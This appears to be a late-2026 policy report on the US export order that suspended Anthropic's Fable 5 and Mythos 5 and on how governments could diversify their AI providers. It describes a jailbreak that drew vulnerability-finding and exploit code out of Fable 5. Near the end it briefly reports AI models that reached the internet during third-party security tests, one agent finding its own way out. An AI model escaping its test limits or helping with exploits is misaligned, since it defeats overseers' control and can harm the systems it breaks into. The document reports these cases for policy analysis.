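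On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to give them information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) uses reports from several outlets to reconstruct what happened the next day. After a series of tense calls between officials and Anthropic, the order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday.

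Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

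Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A billing address doesn't establish the user's nationality, and many requests come from a company's software rather than a person. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

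On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for approved American organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions Lutnick attached. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

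Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks over 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, so foreign customers got back a slightly less useful model after a negotiation that did not include their governments.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, though the laws he cited concern civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. That weekend on X, David Sacks explained the administration's thinking more fully. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

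IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* reports that officials told Politico export controls were a last resort after hours of pleading. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. Both accounts could be accurate if the 90-minute deadline came at the end of those hours.

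Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's AI testing centre, CAISI, does such evaluations. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

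The other reported reason, Chinese access to Mythos, comes from a Semafor article of 13 June, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). One unnamed person told Albergotti that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed the model. Albergotti wrote that it was unclear which group this was, how it had gained access and how the White House knew.

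The claim changed as other outlets repeated it. In Nolan's version, the group had already used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described a worry that a group might use it to get in. Semafor's article, as updated that evening, supports neither version. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when it discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

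The suspicion may have concerned a Glasswing partner. Anthropic had shown the government a list of 111 organisations that were to get Mythos, then added about 50 more without promptly telling officials, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. The additions included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links with China. Wired later identified it as SK Telecom, which developed the A.X K1 model.

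SK Telecom denies having any ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the company had seven employees and about $1.9 million in revenue there in 2024, though other companies in its parent group have much larger interests in China. Anthropic had revoked SK Telecom's access at the White House's request days before the export order. If this was the group that Semafor's source had in mind, the problem was already over and was a poor reason to cut off everyone else.

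The Post also reported that the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks, which would make Amazon's warning the final trigger rather than the sole cause. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, which is a reason for some caution about an account that makes Amazon's role look smaller.

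### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the grounds for it. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the supposed jailbreak was essentially a request that the model read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to all frontier labs would halt nearly all their new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and public procedures.

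Anthropic later tested weaker models on the material in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, but about 100 security professionals made a similar point in an open letter, writing that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and weaponising flaws.

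Officials could reply that the next bypass mattered more than this one. Only the safeguards on Fable 5 kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic also concedes that no provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If so, a government must either forbid models with these abilities or specify which jailbreaks it will tolerate.

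On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the worrying ability was unique to one developer and whether the department had tested every model, including open-weight ones, against the same standard (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that the order could not help because the danger comes from AI becoming more capable in general.

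### Carney and the European Commission

Mark Carney responded on 14 June, during a visit to Ireland, that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", but that it would be wrong to accept it and not "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He also acknowledged that Washington had identified "some risks" in the models. His case for diversifying holds even if the order was justified, because a customer loses access to the model either way.

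Carney, who ran the central banks of Canada and then England, compared the danger with the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The comparison is loose, because losses spread from bank to bank in 2008, while the other labs' models kept running in June.

The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was assessing the practical consequences and that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). He also said the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). Both officials seemed at least as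 interested in keeping access to American models as in replacing them.

French politicians were blunter. The former prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug infrastructure they control, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues instead that the incident was probably a security problem that needed better governance, and certainly not a kill switch for Europe.

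The order's effects support IAPP's account of the motive. Americans lost access to the models too, and Fable 5 came back for Europeans on the same day as for everyone else. But even if Europe was not the target, it had no protection. The order restricted access by nationality and made no exception for allies, and when Lutnick partly relaxed it, American organisations regained access first.

European researchers disagreed about the remedy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Some wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy. A contract would have done little in June because it could not have obliged Anthropic to break American law, though it might have entitled a customer to compensation. A trade agreement exempting allies from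 such orders would have helped, if the US government had been willing to sign one.

### Which fallbacks would have worked

Axios reported that Virkkunen said Europe wants to avoid depending on "one company or one third country". A fallback that covers dependence on one company may not cover dependence on one third country.

The June cut-off was in one respect an easy test, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and almost any system that used it had run on something else the week before. Some businesses still had to stop mid-task. Greenberg Traurig warns particularly about software that automatically adopts a provider's latest model, since its owners may not know they rely on that model.

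**An older model from the same provider** was the quickest replacement. A customer could send the same requests to Opus 4.8 through the same connection, under the same contract. Greenberg Traurig still advises companies to check their data rules and repeat any required validation before switching. For most office work, the loss of quality would have been tolerable. Opus 4.8 remained available only because Lutnick's order named two models rather than the whole company.

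**A second American provider** would have remained available under an order against the whole of Anthropic. The tax authority in the earlier example could have moved its returns to OpenAI, provided it had already done the four months of preparation. But a customer who wanted an equally new model would not have got one, because Sobhan reports that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed its full public launch. An order against all American models would have made the second contract useless.

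**A provider outside the United States**, such as France's Mistral, could have kept serving its customers under either order. Its models trail the American ones, which matters more for finding software flaws than for reading tax forms. The customer also needs to know where the model runs, because if Mistral served a ministry from an American company's cloud, Washington might be able to interrupt that service too, depending on how it worded the order. The ministry would also have to consider what the French government might do, though a German ministry would presumably worry less about Paris than about Washington.

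Weights downloaded to the customer's own machines would have kept working under either order, even if the model was American. However, a firm with business in the United States might stop using an American open-weight model if the US government banned its use abroad. Anton Leicht told Axios that open Chinese models would be "an attractive back-up" for some applications. But customers relying on downloaded models would have to wait for somebody to publish a better one.

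| Fallback | Order against one company | Order against all American models | What the customer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, same provider | Works only if the order spares older models, as in June | Fails | Very little: software that can switch models, and a test of the older one |
| Second American provider | Works, though its newest model may be restricted | Fails | A contract, a tested connection and staff who know the system |
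| Provider outside the US | Works | Works if it does not run on an American company's cloud | The same, plus trust in another government |
| Downloaded weights, own machines | Works | Works | Processors, staff and a model tested on the actual task |

The cheapest fallbacks protect against the fewest kinds of order, so a ministry has to judge how likely each kind is. Suppose it estimates a 5 per cent chance each year of an order against its American provider alone, and a 1 per cent chance of one against every American lab. A second American provider would then cover five-sixths of the risk. Downloaded weights would also cover the remaining sixth, which might justify the cost of extra machines for a hospital or a power grid.

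A third kind of order, covering only models above a capability threshold, may be more likely than a ban on all American models. An administration official told Axios in June that the other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached, and that any future model crossing that threshold would have to go through the government first. An order based on such a threshold would cover the newest models from every American lab but not the older ones. Adding a second American provider would then do little to preserve access to frontier models, though last year's model from the first provider would keep working.

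A customer's software has to be able to switch to whichever fallback the customer chooses. The consultancy Gartner recommends "model-agnostic" designs, in which the programs around a model do not depend on one provider's product, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

### The Pentagon drops its supplier

The US military has also lost the use of Anthropic's models, but it ended the relationship itself. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, and on 26 February it refused to drop those limits. Hegseth declared on 3 March that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered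 staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the court's opinion.

Anthropic was the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for Chinese firms such as Huawei, according to Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026). It sued, and in August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply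 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. He sets out that record in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

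Like Europe, the Pentagon depends on a model that somebody else controls and fears that whoever controls it will interfere at a bad moment. The Pentagon has this worry even though its supplier, Anthropic, is in the same country. A German ministry could have the same quarrel with a German lab over how the ministry may use the lab's model. Owning the model or holding its weights would protect the ministry more than the supplier's nationality would.

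The timing also shows that choosing to leave a supplier is much easier than losing one. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and Computer Weekly notes that the military used it in the conflict with Iran despite the ban. Anthropic's customers had no notice before they lost access in June.

### China's draft controls

Customers who turn to Chinese models instead need to consider Beijing's export policy. On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of banned or restricted exports. The outright bans would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents used in defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*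 (2026) reports that the commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

The Chinese proposal is almost the opposite of the American order, in which Lutnick stopped foreigners from using a model hosted by its maker. The draft leaves access through websites, apps and programming interfaces alone but would control the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign bank could keep sending questions to a model in Shanghai, but the developer might need a licence to install an unpublished model in the bank's own data centre.

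The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not affect a ministry that has downloaded GLM-5.2. It provides for simplified licensing of future open-source exports, but officials could still refuse a license. That power will matter a good deal if, as Prospect predicts, AI sovereignty comes to depend on Chinese code.

China's proposed controls on AI technologies were still a draft in early December, but developers have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The ministry has not cited a security incident as a reason for the proposal.

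### How much of the June order was about security

Security was a real factor in the June controls. Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, and the controls ended after Anthropic had trained a filter to block their method. In the same weeks, the government also asked OpenAI for restraint, which a grudge against Anthropic would not explain.

But the seriousness of a security failure does not predict whether a cut-off will follow. In July OpenAI's models spent days inside another company's systems, and the US government is not known to have issued a comparable order. This could be because export controls deal with who can obtain a technology, not with accidents during tests, but that would not explain why no such order followed in April, when unknown outsiders were using Mythos Preview without permission. The June jailbreak had the largest consequences of the three incidents, although on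 Anthropic's evidence it revealed nothing that weaker models could not do.

Politics probably explains much of the difference. Officials already distrusted Anthropic over its partner list, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it in March. Sacks denies that the Pentagon dispute played any part, and there is no direct evidence that it did. Still, the procedure left plenty of room for political considerations. Kessler told Congress that other departments review licence applications but not necessarily letters of this kind. Lutnick also described an aim well beyond fixing a jailbreak when he lifted the controls, writing that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

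A foreign government therefore cannot estimate its risk of a cut-off from a lab's security record alone. It also has to consider how far the lab's newest model is ahead of other models, and how well both the lab and the government itself get on with the White House. A ministry that had picked its provider for its strong safeguards might well have chosen Anthropic, and would have lost access to Fable 5 on the model's third day.

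## Whether several providers would fail together

A government that fears losing its AI provider can use several. This protects it well against unrelated failures, but hardly at all against a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables every provider at once. A US government order against every American lab would be one example. Technical causes are harder to spot in advance, because a customer seldom sees what its providers have in common.

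### What a second and a third provider add

Suppose that each year a provider has an 8 per cent chance of a failure of its own, such as a break-in that forces it to shut down, and there is also a 2 per cent chance of an event that stops every provider. A ministry with one provider keeps its service only if neither happens. The chance of that is 0.92 × 0.98, or about 90.2 per cent, so its risk of losing the service is about 9.8 per cent.

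With three providers, the ministry loses everything if the shared event happens, or if all three providers fail separately. The chance is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08³, or about 2.1 per cent, and nearly all of that is the shared 2 per cent. An official who forgot about the shared event would multiply three risks of 9.8 per cent and get about 0.1 per cent, which is some twenty times too low. (Even 2.1 per cent is slightly too high, because it treats failures in March and September as if they happened together.)

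Now suppose the same percentages apply to thefts of customers' data, and the ministry sends every document to all three providers. A thief needs to breach only one of them. The chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.98 × 0.92³, or about 23.7 per cent.

| Number of providers | Chance that all fail (loss of service) | Chance that at least one fails (data exposure) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
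| 2 | 2.6% | 17.1% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 23.7% |

Adding a second provider removes most of the risk that diversification can remove. Adding a third lowers the chance of a total loss by only about half a percentage point and raises the chance of a data breach by almost seven points. A ministry with two providers would gain more from halving the shared risk than from adding a third provider. Halving it, for instance by choosing providers in different clouds, would lower the ministry's chance of a total loss to about 1.6 per cent.

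The ministry could also divide its documents between providers instead of copying them to each, but this exposes more data on average than using only the safer provider if the other is much less secure. If the first has a 5 per cent annual chance of a breach and the second 15 per cent, a ministry that gives everything to the first can expect to expose an average of 5 per cent of its data a year. If it splits its documents equally, the average rises to 10 per cent. Splitting does reduce the chance that everything leaks in the same year, from 5 per cent to 0.75 per cent if the breaches are independent. That might appeal to a defence ministry whose files are dangerous mainly in combination. The average matters more for a tax authority, because each exposed return harms a different taxpayer.

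A tax authority can avoid much of this trade-off by sending real returns only to the more secure provider and testing its connection to the backup provider with made-up returns. The backup then holds no real data until the authority needs to use it.

These percentages are invented, and nobody can determine the shared 2 per cent from a lab's record. But researchers have measured how often other supposedly separate systems fail together.

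### Separately written programs

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable through N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. Airbus already used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310 airliner. If two programs each fail once in a thousand cases and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million cases.

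Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

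Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at the same rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared failures occurred across the two universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. The students found the same parts of the geometry difficult. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, but a computer's rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero.

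Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and they concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently. Governments have a similar problem with AI providers. They can't wait for enough joint failures to measure the risk, so they have to look for what the providers share.

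In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. The agents calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs written by different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

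Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, and a group of three that voted failed on 131. These averages slightly overstate the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single programs' failures. Comparing the worst results is more informative. The worst program failed on 10,469 cases, but no group of three failed on more than 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made and left those that several shared, just as the ministry with three providers was left with its 2 per cent.

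### The argument over software monoculture

An attacker, unlike a student or coding agent making an honest mistake, looks for a flaw that many victims share. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that this made Microsoft's dominance a danger to national security. Windows accounted for 94 per cent of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002, so a worm that could infect one computer could spread to almost any other. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published the report, had already warned about Microsoft during the American antitrust case, but said the report's conclusions were independent of its own.

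Geer and colleagues distinguished between having spare systems and having different ones. Spare computers protect against random faults, but they don't help if they share a flaw and an attack can reach them all. By that standard, a firm that buys Claude through two clouds has a spare, and it would need a contract for another lab's model to have a different system.

The main objection to diversity was cost. In *Monoculture* (2003), a published exchange between Geer and Aucsmith, Aucsmith pointed out that an airline doesn't buy as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. It standardises because that makes the planes cheaper to buy, fly and maintain. The comparison is fair for a single company but weaker for a government, because citizens can't switch to another tax authority the way passengers can book with another airline that flies different planes.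 A government that standardises all its ministries on one model is closer to a country where every airline flies the same plane.

Bruce Schneier helped write the 2003 report, but in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) he found three faults in its reasoning. First, computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, settings and antivirus programs, which is why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, he thought the report had understated the drawbacks of diversity, since experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can configure two. Third, two or three suppliers provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties traditionally grown in South America, and a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts.

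Schneier's last point and the original report are both right, but about different harms. Each additional system gives an attacker who wants to steal data another way in, since breaching the weakest one is enough, but an attacker who wants to stop a service has to disable them all. Schneier still considered monoculture dangerous, but thought it more important to invest in protecting the systems people already had.

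### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The most costly recent example was a faulty software update, not an attack. CrowdStrike, the security company that OpenAI later hired to check its findings on the Hugging Face break-in, sent the update to its customers' Windows computers on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of its software expected 21 inputs but another part supplied only 20. When the update made the software look for the missing input, the whole computer crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch, partly because they accepted any value for the 21st input.

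CrowdStrike's update was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In that time it crashed about 8.5 million computers. Television stations went off the air and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. Delta Air Lines estimated that its cancelled flights cost it more than $500 million, Fortune (2024) reported.

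Yet the update affected fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) attributes the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's use by many organisations that run critical services. This weakens Schneier's first objection. The Storm worm also infected at most about 1 per cent of possible victims, but a small share of the world's computers can do much of its important work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which ran an exercise on the American government's reliance on a few IT suppliers, says that there is no agreed measure of when a monoculture exists. The CrowdStrike outage shows that market share alone is not an adequate measure.

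An airline and a hospital that bought their booking systems, networks and computers from different companies might still have stopped working on the same morning because both used CrowdStrike's security product. But computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they didn't use the faulty file, according to the company's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*.

CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers choose when to install them. This is an easy way to add diversity, because the machines differ only in when they get the update. A government could similarly let one office try a new version of an AI model while the others stay on the old one, provided the lab keeps the old one running.

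### Different models, same mistakes

A tax authority might use a second model as a standby or as a check on the first. The check works only if the two models misread different returns. Several research groups have measured how often models make the same errors. Their results are of little use for predicting whether providers would suffer outages or break-ins together, because two models that misread the same return may run in separate data centres with separate security.

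*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A government would naturally want to buy the two best models, but those are likely to share more errors than weaker ones would.

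Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Earlier research put the figure for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3. Those forecasters answered different questions, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

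Under a standard formula, if *k* models have errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging their estimates reduces error only as much as averaging *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent estimates would. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 among small models that estimated quantities, which makes 30 estimates from different models equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Using another measure, *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 models that interpret images had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. That result is probably the most relevant to an office that reads scanned receipts.

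Choosing models from different developers helps somewhat. In *Hidden Clones*, the correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a smaller difference, 0.53 against 0.46, on a mixed set of questions. The study of small models found no difference distinguishable from chance.

Chen also shows that comparing models two at a time can hide the worst risk. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong:

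- In one case, the first model misses questions 1 and 2, the second misses 1 and 3, and the third misses 1 and 4. Any two models share one error, and all three fail on question 1.
- In the other, the first misses 1 and 2, the second misses 2 and 3, and the third misses 1 and 3. Any two models again share one error, but there is no question that all three get wrong.

How often pairs of models fail together does not show how often all of them would. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 models failed the same 17 problems, or about 5 per cent. The rate predicted from the correlations between pairs was about 2 per cent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

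Combining models can still be worthwhile. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent. That was 44 per cent of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The share fell below 30 per cent when the same model wrote all the programs.

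Voting among models can also be less accurate than using the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but it was often outvoted. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Giving the weakest model as much say as the best presumably also made the vote less accurate.

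The tax authority would therefore do better to rely on its best model and have a human inspector review any return where a second model disagrees. This would catch some errors, but not those that both models make.

### What AI providers have in common

Most frontier labs depend on Nvidia's processors. A halt in production would hurt them only slowly, but a flaw in the software that controls the processors could affect several labs at once. Shared cloud providers are a more immediate concern, because two labs may rent machines in the same data centre. Customers can at least ask each lab where it will run their work and choose labs that use different data centres.

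Overlap in ordinary business software is harder to check. In October, Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal systems through products Anthropic buys from other firms. If a rival lab uses the same products, the same flaw could let an intruder into both labs, and a ministry that buys from both would probably never learn that they share a supplier.

In the summer of 2026, the same kind of mistake at one shared supplier let models from two competing labs break into real businesses. Meta said that Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI labs, had mistakenly given Meta's model internet access, CTV News reported. Irregular described this as exactly the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Model’s Hack Mirrors Previous OpenAI and Anthropic Security Breaches*. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also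 names OpenAI among the labs whose models got out during tests with Irregular, but PYMNTS treats OpenAI's case as different because the agent found its own way onto the internet.

Providers can also go down together for reasons nobody has established. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok were out of service at the same time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called outages common but simultaneous ones unusual. A customer with contracts at both OpenAI and Anthropic could have lost its main provider and its backup on the same morning.

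CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the companies identified no common cause, so they may share a weak point or the overlap may have been chance. If each service were down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be down together for only about half a minute a year. Pure chance therefore looks unlikely, but even without a shared weak point, outages may cluster at busy times of day. One failure could also cause the next, if users of the first service switch to the others and overload them. A standby would then be least reliable when many customers needed it, so a ministry might want a contract that reserves capacity for its own use.

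Open-weight models running on a ministry's own machines would have kept working during an outage at the labs. But users download many of these models from Hugging Face, whichever company or country made them. If the intruders in July had altered those models, a ministry that downloaded an American, a French and a Chinese model as separate fallbacks could have received three corrupted copies from the same website. If the site had instead gone offline, a ministry that had not already downloaded a fallback might have had none.

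Hugging Face says the intruder moved through its systems over a weekend, and that serious alerts now reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. Users such as ministries can also protect themselves by downloading their fallback models in advance, keeping them on their own disks and comparing each file's digital fingerprint with one that the developer publishes outside Hugging Face. Someone who broke into Hugging Face in July could not have changed a copy that a ministry had saved in June, though the fingerprint check won't reveal a fault that was in the model before its developer released it.

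## Whether the alternatives are safer, and what they cost

Adding a second provider that is much less secure than the first can leave a country's data more exposed. A government choosing between Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Z.ai in China would want to know how well each protects itself compared with OpenAI or Anthropic. No published comparison shows this. Testers have studied the models far more closely than they have studied the companies, and have measured how capable the models are, what they cost and how often they cheat.

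### How well labs guard their weights

The usual yardstick comes from RAND (2024), whose *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a system can probably keep out:

- Level 1 stops amateurs and hackers who attack at random.
- Level 2 stops professional hackers who make a moderate effort.
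- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the lab's own disgruntled employees.
- Level 4 stops most operations by the leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups.
- Level 5 stops the most capable states even when the lab is a priority for them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a group of specialists is working on a standard for it.

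RAND lists security measures for each level. At level 3 a lab needs two independent layers of security, and at level 4 it needs four, along with hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. At a limit of one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, which gives the lab time to notice.

The security reviews that Anthropic disputes put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, similarly estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, but said nobody states this publicly. A later RAND report on protecting labs' research ideas says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. Mistral, Cohere, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have no comparable public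 rating.

Even a full set of ratings would cover only one of the five harms, model theft. RAND did not consider how to protect models against tampering, keep them available, or secure customers' files. A lab could reach level 4 and still be careless with the tax returns that a ministry sends it.

The levels are also irrelevant to open-weight models, since RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model. A ministry that runs Z.ai's GLM-5.2 still has to secure its own machines.

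If a lab keeps its weights secret, its location can affect how well it protects them. RAND warns that this is much harder in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil. That is a reason not to rely on an unreleased Chinese model staying secret, and to favour a lab in a country with stronger legal limits on its intelligence services.

### Policies and incidents at the smaller providers

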